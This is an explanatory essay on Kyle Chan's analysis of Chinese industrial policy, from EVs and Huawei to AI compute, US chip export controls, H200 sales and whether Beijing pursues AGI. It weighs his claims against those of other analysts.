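# Kyle Chan on Chinese Industrial Policy and US-China AI Competition

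## How Chan explains Chinese industrial policy

Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen industries through subsidies, loans, procurement, regulation or protection from competition. China's government has used it for decades in industries from steel and shipbuilding to solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles (EVs) and AI. Chinese firms now dominate several of those industries. Analysts disagree about how much the state contributed to that dominance and at what cost, which matters for judging whether the same methods will work for AI.

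Kyle Chan studies these questions at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. His Brookings profile, *Kyle Chan*, lists degrees from the University of Chicago, the London School of Economics and Princeton, where he earned a doctorate in sociology and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher. He has also been an adjunct researcher at RAND, a policy research organisation, and he writes a newsletter called High Capacity. He came to the subject by studying how poor countries get richer. He told the podcast host Kaiser Kuo in *Transcript* (2026) that his teachers at Chicago treated coordination problems as minor gaps in market theory, but time in China and India persuaded him that they were central. Electric cars face such a problem because few people buy them until there are charging stations, and few firms build charging stations until there are cars.

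### From a plan in Beijing to a factory

In Chan's account, the process often starts when the central government publishes a list of industries it wants to develop, in a programme such as Made in China 2025 (issued in 2015, with ten target sectors) or in a Five-Year Plan. Under Mao Zedong, the Five-Year Plans set hard production targets for goods like steel. They are much looser now, and in *China's technology long game* Chan describes them as "high-level signaling mechanisms" for local governments and private firms. Ministries and provinces write their own versions, and local officials' evaluations depend partly on meeting the goals.

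Chan told The Wire China, in *Kyle Chan on What We Need to Know About China's Industrial Policy* (2025), that local governments do most of the funding and recruiting of companies, and even a lot of the strategy. Zhengzhou, for instance, won the original iPhone factory of Apple's contractor Foxconn by offering tax breaks, loans, and help with building the plant, housing the workers and finding them. Because many cities want a leading company of their own, the country ends up with many firms making the same thing and competing with each other. Officials in Beijing watch what gains traction, give it more support, and sometimes turn a local experiment into national policy.

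Chan's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2025), given to a body that advises Congress, lists many policy tools besides subsidies: trade barriers, state bank loans, help with land, talent poaching, industrial espionage, and resource deals with foreign governments. He gives most space to a bargain with foreign companies known in Chinese as "market access in exchange for technology". A foreign firm may sell in China if it also manufactures there, often in a joint venture with a Chinese firm that learns the business from it.

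The car industry went through all of this, though its progress was uneven. From the 1950s the state ran its own carmakers with Soviet help, but they made few cars and used outdated methods. In 1984 Beijing Auto and American Motors formed the first joint venture, and by 2000 there were more than 70. Output rose, but critics in China complained that the policy enriched foreign carmakers and produced no independent Chinese brands. Upstarts including Geely and Chery changed this. They entered the business in the late 1990s with local government backing. The central government at first regarded them as "unauthorized" and only later supported them.

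China's push into electric cars was partly an attempt to escape this history. In 2007 Wan Gang, a former Audi engineer who had just become science minister, led a campaign to skip past the foreign incumbents. The government backed battery cars, hybrids and fuel cells at the same time, subsidised buyers, and had cities purchase electric buses and taxis. Beijing and Shanghai used licence-plate rules to restrict ordinary cars but exempted electric ones, and the exemption could be worth a great deal to drivers. Public money also went into chargers and battery research.

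In 2018, Shanghai struck a deal with Tesla for a plant and pressed the company to use Chinese suppliers. Tesla worked with one of them, LK Group, and its Italian subsidiary on a giant casting machine that makes large aluminium car parts. Chinese carmakers soon bought similar machines, some from LK. A Tesla executive in China said that by 2022 the Shanghai plant got over 95 percent of its supplies locally. When Chan testified in February 2025, electric and hybrid vehicles made up more than half of new car purchases in China, far more than Chinese policymakers had recently projected.

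That history is a large part of why Chan rejects the idea that Beijing draws up a plan and everyone else carries it out. China tried something close to that with its state carmakers, and it failed. The firms that did better were ones the planners had not wanted. He is just as sceptical that China's leaders foresaw which industries would succeed. He told Pranav Manie, in *Kyle Chan on China's industrial dynamics*, that "China just kept throwing resources at the issue." When an industry succeeds after decades of support, the early support looks like a brilliant forecast in hindsight.

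Solar power is his example of this persistence. Chinese firms such as Suntech and Yingli grew by selling panels in Europe's subsidised markets. After the 2008 financial crisis those subsidies shrank, and the United States and Europe then imposed tariffs on Chinese panels. China's central government responded with a wave of state bank loans and a huge programme of solar building at home, and the industry survived the loss of its European customers.

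### Huawei and managed competition

But the central government does more than send signals. *Huawei the Hydra* (Phenomenal World, 2025), Chan's review of Eva Dou's book *House of Huawei*, gives a good example from the history of Huawei, the Shenzhen company that makes telecom networks, phones and now AI chips.

In the early 1980s China imported all of its telephone switching equipment. In 1984 it set up Shanghai Bell, a joint venture with a Belgian manufacturer, which trained a generation of Chinese engineers. A consortium of research groups, including an institute under the People's Liberation Army, studied the technology and designed a Chinese switch. The state created a company, Great Dragon, as its chosen champion to sell the switch. Huawei was one of three other Chinese contenders. Ren Zhengfei and some friends had founded it in 1987 to resell other companies' equipment.

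Great Dragon's switches had software problems that all but forced it out of the market. If the company had held a monopoly, Chan writes, its failure would have been a disaster for the whole country. But the government had deliberately left room for several firms, so the industry carried on without its champion. Chan calls this approach "managed competition," in which officials keep a small group of serious firms alive, supervise them, and let them compete. He presents it as an alternative to both a state monopoly and a free market.

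Huawei won that fight with long hours, heavy research spending and partnerships with foreign firms, amid frequent accusations of stealing intellectual property. The state backed it after it had won. China Development Bank opened a $10 billion credit line to finance Huawei equipment abroad, and President Hu Jintao attended some of the signing ceremonies. In 2019 the US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist that cut it off from American chips and software. Huawei sold its Honor phone business in 2020, and its revenue fell 27 percent the next year. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor. Chan presents the recovery as a case of company and state interests aligning, since both now needed a supply chain that Washington could not cut off.

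### Industries that feed one another

Chan's best-known idea is that industries a country supports at the same time can strengthen one another. Chan (2025), in *China's overlapping tech-industrial ecosystems*, compares industrial policy to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece already in place makes the next gap easier to fill. He names four ways in which strength in one industry helps another.

- **Supply.** A new industry finds suppliers nearby and can work with them to change a part.
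- **Demand.** Domestic buyers are already there. If they prefer foreign parts, the government can push them with tariffs or local content rules.
- **Technology.** Know-how carries over. Making polysilicon is useful for both solar cells and chips, and making inverters for solar plants, cars, railways and telecom equipment.
- **Scale.** An input that goes into several industries gets made in larger volumes, and so more cheaply.

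The electric car is an example of all four. CATL and BYD had an edge in car batteries because China already made lithium batteries in large numbers for phones and laptops. The phone industry also supplied touchscreens and electronic controls, and one phone maker, Xiaomi, began making cars itself. Motors came from industrial automation firms such as Inovance, which former Huawei engineers founded. Hesai and Robosense made lidar, the laser sensors that let a car measure distances. China's conventional car industry, already the world's largest, supplied seats, brakes and mirrors.

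Industries also help their suppliers. Car batteries gave battery makers more volume and experience, which lowers the cost of grid storage and so makes solar plants more useful. Chan calls this "industrial coevolution". It also affects how one should judge the policy, because a car industry that earns little may still be worth having if it helps the battery, sensor and robot industries. Chan told The Wire China that self-driving cars draw on nearly all of these industries.

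Chan describes mechanisms and gives examples, but he does not estimate how large the spillovers are. The essay is better at explaining how a lead grows than how it starts. In one of his examples, the link between two industries helps the weak one, chips, at the expense of the strong one, cars. Foreign companies supplied over 90 percent of Chinese carmakers' chips, but the industry ministry has been pressing the carmakers to buy Chinese ones.

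The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) later gave much the same account. It describes an "industrial commons", a shared base of skills and suppliers that any Chinese firm can draw on. Chan had testified to the commission nine months earlier, so the paper is weaker confirmation than an independent study would be. The commission also gives more credit to "comprehensive strategic planning" than Chan does.

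### Two newspaper essays

In May 2025 Chan published a much bolder version of the argument in The New York Times, under the headline "In the Future, China Will Be Dominant. The U.S. Will Be Irrelevant." Kuo, in Sinica's *On Kyle Chan's NYT Op-Ed*, doubts that Chan chose the headline. Kuo says the essay opens by suggesting that historians may date the start of a "Chinese century" to the first months of Donald Trump's second term. It describes how China's industries reinforce one another and attacks American policy for hostility to immigrants, cuts to research, and too much faith in tariffs.

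Kuo agreed with most of it but disliked the framing. He warned against overstating how coherent or inevitable China's rise is, and thought that talk of a Chinese or an American century hides how much the two countries depend on each other. That seems right, and Chan's other work from the same weeks supports this view. In an interview with The Wire China, published on 1 June, Chan talks at length about waste, amateurish local officials and companies that make no money. Eighteen months of news also cannot confirm or refute a forecast about a century.

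His January 2026 essay in the Financial Times made a narrower claim that is easier to check. Western firms took know-how into China for decades, but in a growing number of cases, according to Kuo's summary, the Chinese firm is now at or near the frontier and the Western one is learning. Examples he and Chan discussed included very fast car charging and lithium iron phosphate batteries, a cheaper type without nickel or cobalt. Asia Times has collected others: Ford licenses battery technology from CATL for a plant in Michigan, and over a third of the new molecules that Western drug companies licensed in the previous year originated in China. Technology still flows into China too, and Chan and Kuo also discussed what China wants from the United States, including programming tools and talent.

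In his 2025 testimony, Chan urged Washington to reverse the old bargain by offering Chinese companies access to the American market in exchange for their battery and car technology. This would be difficult because Chinese officials know the bargain well, having used it to acquire foreign technology. Chan himself says the Ministry of Commerce has told carmakers to keep their core EV technology in China.

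### "Full Stack": the same methods applied to AI

In June 2025 RAND published the most detailed application of these ideas to AI, *Full Stack*, with Chan as lead author (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025). *Full Stack* covers Chinese support for every layer of the AI stack: energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. Much of the analysis is about compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models.

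At the chip layer, the main tool is the state investment fund. According to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, the largest, known in the industry as the Big Fund, began with 138.7 billion yuan and received another 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or about $98 billion in all. The money went to chipmakers such as SMIC and YMTC and to their equipment and materials suppliers. Between 2000 and 2023, government guidance funds, which invest public money in companies much as venture capital firms do, put nearly a quarter of their capital into AI-related firms.

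Chan (2025), in *China's AI industrial policy*, describes a national plan for data centres called the National Integrated Computing Network. It is meant to increase the country's total compute by locating data centres in the western provinces, where renewable power is plentiful.

Local governments also give companies compute vouchers, which pay part of their computing bills. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) lists them among local incentives that include subsidies for models and schemes to attract talent. Hangzhou budgets 250 million yuan a year for its programme, according to Lawfare. In January 2026, eight central ministries named vouchers in a national guideline on AI in manufacturing. Vouchers thus went from local to national policy, much as Chan's general account would predict.

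The vouchers also encourage customers to choose Chinese chips. Beijing's Yizhuang development zone refunds 40 percent of the bill if the chips are Chinese and 30 percent if they are not. On a bill of 10 million yuan, the customer ends up paying 6 million instead of 7 million. A provider using Chinese chips can therefore charge about 17 percent more for the same work without raising the customer's final cost.

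At the model layer, local governments have set up research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Lab, which do basic research, write industry standards and train people. Officials also favour open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt, because wide use helps Chinese firms catch up with American platforms. Across all the layers, policymakers aim for a productive, sanction-proof industry. They are less concerned with being first to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks), though some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, are pursuing it.

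Chan and colleagues think the policy will probably speed up Chinese AI, but they say that the government allocates AI chips to companies inefficiently, some data centres are badly built, and China still has far less compute than the United States. They see export controls as the main obstacle. These US and allied rules restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and state money cannot easily get around them. Because compute is short, Chinese companies have to choose between building better models now, usually with foreign chips, and protecting themselves from future sanctions by using Chinese chips. The extra 10 points in Yizhuang's voucher give companies a small financial incentive to choose Chinese chips.

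Chan's account gives reason to expect the EV approach to work less well in AI. When twenty cities each back a car factory, most of the money may be lost, but steel and motors are plentiful enough that a good firm can still get what it needs. Advanced AI chips are scarce, so when some go to a badly planned local data centre, good laboratories have fewer to use.

Overall, *Full Stack* forecasts that Chinese AI will "likely remain at least a close second" to American AI, a more modest claim than the newspaper headline a month earlier. It attributes most of the growth to private technology companies, with help from the state.

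### Price wars, surplus and credit

The usual objection to Chinese industrial policy is that it leads to overproduction and leaves few firms profitable, and Chan largely agrees. Firms often pursue volume over profit, he told Manie, partly because local officials are more likely to be promoted if they can point to a new factory. Companies also expand in the hope that a friendly local government will rescue them. The resulting price wars have left solar, wind, battery and EV firms with thin margins or none, and so with little to spend on the research that would keep them ahead. The central government tells everyone to invest in priority industries while warning them not to over-invest, which Chan compares to driving with a foot on the gas and the brake at the same time.

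Chan partly defends this waste by pointing out that market economies also have bubbles, in which investors pile into firms with no profits and a few good companies emerge. The comparison is only half convincing, because a market bubble ends when investors stop paying, while Chan himself says that Chinese local governments long kept "zombie" industries going because they feared layoffs and unrest. His better argument is that the waste produces information. China tries several approaches at once and many fail, but from the leadership's point of view the overall progress justifies the cost. It may not justify the cost for Chinese households, and Chan grants that the policy "is not a strategy for generating demand".

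DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) argue in *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* that if Chinese factory output keeps growing faster than demand at home, other countries must absorb the surplus, and that they will resist with tariffs and industrial policies of their own. Chan and Gerard DiPippo, who also co-authored *Full Stack*, largely agree on this. Chan says that Beijing has "a tin ear" for other countries' worries about their workers and producers, and he listed Brazil, Indonesia and the European Union among those already pushing back.

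There are also few signs of restraint. The research firm Rhodium Group, in *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, describes a shift from supporting chosen sectors to an "industrial policy of everything", which covers mature industries and obscure supply chain inputs as well as new technology. The US Chamber of Commerce, in its preface to Rhodium Group's *The Next Generation of Chinese Industrial Policy* (2026), says Beijing is "doubling down". This can be true even if, as Chan emphasizes, the state steers loosely. His theory helps explain the policy's breadth, because if every industry is a possible input to another, it is never obviously safe to let one go. Lu Feng, a Peking University professor whose work Chan has introduced to English readers, defends roughly that position, while other Chinese economists would let the low-wage, polluting industries leave. Chan has not taken a side.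 The idea that industries reinforce one another is a limited guide to policy because it provides no rule for when to stop adding industries to support.

It is harder to tell how much of the success the state caused. Chan's evidence is mostly case histories, which can be read in more than one way. Local governments backed Geely and Chery, but the central government had tried to keep such firms out. EV sales far exceeded official projections. DiPippo and colleagues also point out that China's real exchange rate has fallen since 2021, mainly because prices have risen more slowly there than elsewhere, and that this has made Chinese exports more competitive, adding to whatever advantage industrial policy gave them.

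Persistence, the factor Chan puts most weight on, has the same problem. He says the policy succeeded where it did because the government stayed consistent. But the government also stayed consistent in industries where the policy did not work, or has not yet. Semiconductors were on the list of target technologies in 1978, along with solar power, and have been central to Chinese policy ever since. They had the state funds, the joint ventures, the poached engineers and the enormous domestic market. China has made a lot of progress in catching up on older types of chip, but Chan told The Wire China in 2025 that there was "still a huge gap" at the cutting edge.

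## Chips and US export controls

American policy helps keep that gap open. Donald Trump's first administration stopped Taiwan's TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, from making Huawei's chips, and kept the Dutch company ASML from selling China its best chipmaking machines. In October 2022 and in 2023, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. On 16 April 2026, Chan gave his view of these controls to the House select committee on China at a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

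In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told the committee that US export controls slow Chinese AI in the near term because Chinese laboratories cannot get enough compute, but that over the medium and long term they "may ultimately accelerate China's chip development efforts". He did not ask Congress to drop the controls. He wants to keep American technology away from the Chinese military and preserve the lead of American models, but he wants Washington to put most of its effort into strengthening AI at home.

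Another witness that day, Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, wanted stricter controls. He urged Congress to "hold the line on export controls" and close the loopholes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). He compared selling China the best AI chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race.

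### Making chips without the best machines

A chip factory prints circuits onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, by projecting patterns of light onto it. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML makes them. Chinese factories have to use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead, the best of which use 193 nanometres.

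An older machine can still produce a very fine pattern through multi-patterning, which splits the pattern into several coarser ones and prints them on the same layer in separate passes. Each extra pass takes machine time and can ruin chips if it doesn't line up almost perfectly with the one before. As a hypothetical example, if each extra pass spoiled 2 percent of the remaining good chips on a wafer, only about two-thirds would work after 20 extra passes. Because the factory pays for the whole wafer, each good chip would cost about 50 percent more, before counting the cost of the extra passes.

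Chan calls this manufacturing problem China's main near-term bottleneck. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, makes fairly advanced chips with older tools but struggles with both quality and quantity. It is working on a finer process, according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a reprint of a Nikkei Asia report. Chinese companies are also trying to replace the foreign machines. SMIC has begun testing a Chinese-made DUV machine, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, though Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

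Huawei has responded by connecting many weaker chips into one system. Many of the calculations in training an AI model can run side by side, so a large group of slower chips can match a smaller group of fast ones if data moves between them quickly enough. Huawei learned a lot about moving data by building telecom networks. Its CloudMatrix 384 and Atlas 950 SuperPoD systems offer strong total performance but use more electricity than American equivalents for the same work. China can probably supply the extra power, since it added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. The larger drawback is that these systems need more chips, and Chinese factories have trouble producing good ones.

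### How much China makes and spends

Chan's figures on Chinese chips show fast growth. Citing the research firm IDC, he says that domestic chips made up nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and that Huawei made about half of those sales. Before 2023, Nvidia, the American company that dominates the field, had 90 percent or more of the market. For 2026, he gives planned output of 750,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950PR chips, from Reuters, and 500,000 AI chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company, from Bloomberg.

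Market share can be misleading here because the export controls took many of Nvidia's products off the Chinese market. If Chinese firms sell 10 chips and Nvidia sells 90, and a ban then cuts Nvidia's sales to 15, the Chinese share rises from 10 to 40 percent even though Chinese firms sell no more chips than before.

A comparison with American output is more informative. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026), testimony to the Senate banking committee by David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, uses estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Measured in units of Nvidia's B300 chip, they put American production in 2026 at 6.89 million and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, or 0.9 to 2.3 percent of the American total. Feith also says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Dividing Chan's 750,000 chips by five to eight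 gives roughly 94,000 to 150,000, which falls within the think tank's range, so Chan's and Feith's figures are compatible.

Another of Chan's figures is probably wrong. His original written statement, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), cites Nikkei for the claim that Chinese factories aim to raise their advanced output from 20,000 wafers per year to 100,000 within one to two years. The Nikkei report doesn't specify whether the numbers are monthly or annual, but Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* treats them as monthly, which is how the industry usually states capacity.

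Rough arithmetic supports reading the figures as monthly. A standard wafer holds perhaps 60 to 90 AI chips, so 20,000 wafers a year would yield 1.2 to 1.8 million chips if every one worked. But Huawei and Cambricon alone planned 1.25 million for 2026, SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors, and a large share of advanced Chinese chips are defective. If the figures are monthly, Chan understated both current output and the target by a factor of twelve.

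The target may still be out of reach. An executive at a foreign equipment maker that supplies SMIC told Nikkei that expanding quickly would be hard under the restrictions, and other sources said that even a drastic increase would be unlikely to meet Chinese demand. Officials help ration the capacity among chip designers, with Huawei first and Cambricon next. The government still keeps several firms competing, as it did with telephone switches, but it now has to choose which of them can manufacture.

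China is also far behind on spending. Alibaba, one of its largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of a little over $160 billion each, which is about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure. The comparison is rough, because Alibaba's figure is a minimum and its yearly spending may be uneven. State money does not close the gap. The Big Fund's roughly $98 billion for chips is less than the four American companies' average for 2026 alone.

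R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, drew a similar conclusion in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), a June podcast with Chan. He thought the free cash flow of a few American companies was probably larger than what the Chinese state could marshal for AI.

### What the controls slowed

If Chinese laboratories have so much less money, they might be short of compute even without export controls. Chan names both causes and does not try to separate them. But there is good evidence that the controls matter in their own right. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Servers with Nvidia's newer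 Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow into China, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the rules permit, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Companies that order inferior cards on that scale have money to spend and cannot buy what they want with it. (By late 2026 Beijing's own import limits, described below, were adding to the shortage.)

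It is harder to say how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI. In April, Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the best American ones. He attributes the small gap partly to more efficient models, smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

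Chinese companies can also legally rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, without moving any hardware. Feith describes another legal route, created by an accidental gap in the rules. The Biden administration had folded its limits on Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries into a broader rule, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing in May 2025 without replacing it. Subsidiaries in places like Malaysia could then apparently buy servers full of Blackwell chips until the Commerce Department clarified the rules on 31 May 2026.

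This weakens one inference people might draw from Chan's testimony, which presents the narrow gap between Chinese and American models as a sign that controls have limited effect. The controls of 2022 to 2026 let many chips through, so we can't tell from the gap what well-enforced controls would do. If anything like a third of China's compute was contraband, I would expect them to have a noticeably larger effect, at least for a few years.

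### What the controls sped up

Chan's long-term claim is more interesting but much harder to test. He says the controls sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese system and made chip self-sufficiency a priority, but he also says the effort goes back decades. China founded its two largest contract chipmakers, Hua Hong in the 1990s and SMIC in 2000, and in 2014 it announced plans to lead in every major part of the industry by 2030. This history makes it hard to tell what the controls added.

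Feith argues that US export controls caused very little of China's push for self-reliance. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail without facing comparable controls, and the Communist Party wanted self-reliance long before 2022. He also argues that China is falling further behind in AI chips, and that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei could grow to 17 times by 2027.

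This shows that China would have tried anyway, but not that it would have tried as hard or got as far. Chinese chipmakers had state money before the controls, but they lacked customers. AI developers bought from Nvidia, and Chinese companies that designed their own chips had TSMC or Samsung manufacture them. An executive at one such company told Nikkei that things are now "totally different from the past", because all the designers have turned to factories in China. In Chan's theory of industrial ecosystems, nearby demand is one of the main things that help a weak industry improve. On that view, the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers that years of subsidy had not. Huawei is already adapting to its new customers by making its chips more compatible with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, so that developers can switch more easily.

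That argument works for controls on finished chips. Controls on chipmaking machines are different, because they limit how much Chinese factories can make for their new customers. The machine controls have pushed Chinese toolmakers to try harder, but if SMIC had EUV machines, it would surely be making more AI chips today, and more cheaply. Chan makes a single claim about both kinds of control, which I think is the weakest point in his testimony. Someone could agree with him about Huawei's new customers and still want the tightest possible limits on machines. Feith wants those limits, and says that equipment may be the most important export-control issue.

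In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026), Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University, argues that new controls would hardly add to China's efforts, because Beijing already assumes that Washington could cut it off at any moment. Bresnick points out that the Chinese government has told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half of their tools at home. If that is right, whatever the controls did to spur China on has already happened, and relaxing them would not reverse it. Bresnick still describes controls as only a delaying tactic, which is close to Chan's view of their near-term effect.

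By contrast, Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls backfire. When foreign chips are scarce, Chinese firms depend more on domestic compute, which the state subsidises through schemes like Yizhuang's vouchers. That dependence gives them more reason to follow the state's priorities and to acquire AI capabilities however they can, including by copying American models. The copying leads to calls for tighter controls, and the cycle starts again.

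Charles Sun quotes Chan's testimony as an example of the pattern, but Chan was giving a judgement rather than a measurement, so the quotation adds little evidence. Grey-market prices also count against the theory, because a company that pays triple for an Nvidia server is not responding to the subsidy. Sun concedes that the cycle would break if Chinese chips became too weak to train competitive models, which supporters of tighter controls hope will happen. Sun does not think this has happened yet, and does not want to abandon the controls, which have raised China's costs and slowed some technology transfers.

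In the June podcast, Chan said he does not think Huawei's chips will ever match Nvidia's one for one, and he compared the chase to a fast train trying to catch a bullet train. But he thinks they may become good enough for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. Inference takes up more and more compute as customers set AI agents to work on long tasks. Chan and Feith largely agree about the hardware but disagree about how much China can do with chips that stay inferior. Edelman asked in the same conversation whether American restrictions had strengthened the nationalists in Beijing who wanted to fund this effort, and admitted that "we may never know".

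### The H200 sales

The closest thing to an experiment began when Washington loosened its rules. In late 2025, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is a generation behind Blackwell but better than anything China makes in quantity. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case, subject to security conditions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and under the arrangement the United States charges a 25 percent tariff when they pass through on their way to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

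Beijing then held the chips back, and according to Feith, none had arrived as of April. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, while favouring Chinese chips for inference. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, thought to be up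 to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 percent of its $107.6 billion in data centre revenue. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explaining why that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

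Beijing hardly relaxed its push for domestic chips after Washington eased its controls, even though Chinese companies were desperate for compute. If the controls were the main cause of that push, one would expect Beijing to have relaxed it more. This fits Feith's view that the drive was always China's own. It also fits a version of Chan's view in which the controls started a push that easing them cannot undo, and one episode is not enough to decide between the two. But it is strong evidence against the idea that selling China more chips now would keep it dependent on American technology. Bresnick predicted as much in June, when Beijing had not yet let in any H200s.

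Washington's licensing policy for the H200 was still in place in early December, but Congress was moving towards tighter rules. On 3 December the Senate banking committee chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the package.

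## Whether the United States and China are running the same AI race

Beijing's handling of the H200 also bears on what China wants AI for. In February 2026, before any of the chips had arrived, Chan argued in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) that a government racing towards AGI would have been eager to import as many as possible. He wrote that many people in Washington think one country will reach AGI first, and that its AI systems will then improve themselves so fast that the rival can never catch up. He saw little sign of this idea in Beijing. In June he told the Brookings podcast that China was "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously and want it everywhere, but don't organise their policy around a moment when machines match people.

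### Officials and founders

China's 2017 national AI plan mentions AGI once, in a line about mathematical models. AI Plus, the government's programme to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, science, education and public services, does not refer directly to AGI. Nor did Xi Jinping when he spoke at a Politburo study session on AI in 2025.

The Politburo did use the term in 2023. But the Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", and Chan thinks officials mostly intend that. He cites a People's Daily article that followed the meeting and contrasted general AI with systems built for a single task. The article fits his reading less well than he suggests, because the passage he quotes equates general AI with "strong AI" and describes machines that draw inferences as people do and solve new problems creatively, which is close to what Americans mean by AGI.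 CSET's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, puts the Chinese term first on its list of misconceptions about China's pursuit of AGI. The People's Daily article also said that general AI was still in its "early stages", according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and think tank that covers Chinese technology, and this helps Chan more than the translation does.

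Chan gives several reasons for Beijing's attitude. Chinese officials are less sure than American executives that today's methods will soon lead to AGI. They also seem to expect that China could catch up if someone else reached it first. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, told a conference in Beijing that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once someone has shown that it works, and cited EVs as an example. Policymakers also see AI as a technology like electricity, computers and the internet, which made many industries more productive. AI Plus resembles Internet Plus, a 2015 programme. Chan writes that nobody "won" the internet and that the contest was over who could make the most of it.

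He added a practical motive in *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a New York Times podcast interview with Ross Douthat in May 2026. China's labour force peaked more than a decade ago and young people don't want factory jobs, so the country needs robots to keep its factories.

Many Chinese founders, however, do talk like their American counterparts. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said "Our destination is AGI", and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin named his company after his "moonshot" attempt to reach it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a talk in 2025 about going past AGI to a superintelligence that improves itself. In his February post, Chan quoted or described the leaders of five such companies and said they discuss AGI "quite frequently". A month later he called them "some exceptions" and named only Liang and Wu.

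The February version is more accurate. These five companies include most of China's best-known AI developers, and in Chan's own account of industrial policy, companies supply much of the initiative. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes how one of them, Z.ai, hopes to reach AGI by giving a model hands and feet, letting it act in the world, and training it on the results. Chan presents robotics as an alternative to the AGI race, but Z.ai treats it as part of the way to AGI.

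### Efficiency

Chan wrote in a March 2026 Brookings essay, *China is running multiple AI races*, that Chinese developers compete instead on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into the physical world.

Much of the work on efficiency concerns how a model uses computation. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. An ordinary model uses all of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, on every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups at a time. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 50 billion for each token, it does about a twentieth of the calculation of an ordinary model the same size, though it still has to keep all of its parameters in memory.

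Long documents also require a lot of computation. Standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A text of 100,000 tokens needs about five billion. Sparse attention selects the earlier tokens that look most relevant and skips the rest. If it selects 2,000 for each token, the total falls to about 200 million comparisons, plus some computation to make the selection. DeepSeek used this method in its V3.2 model, which Chan says nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning.

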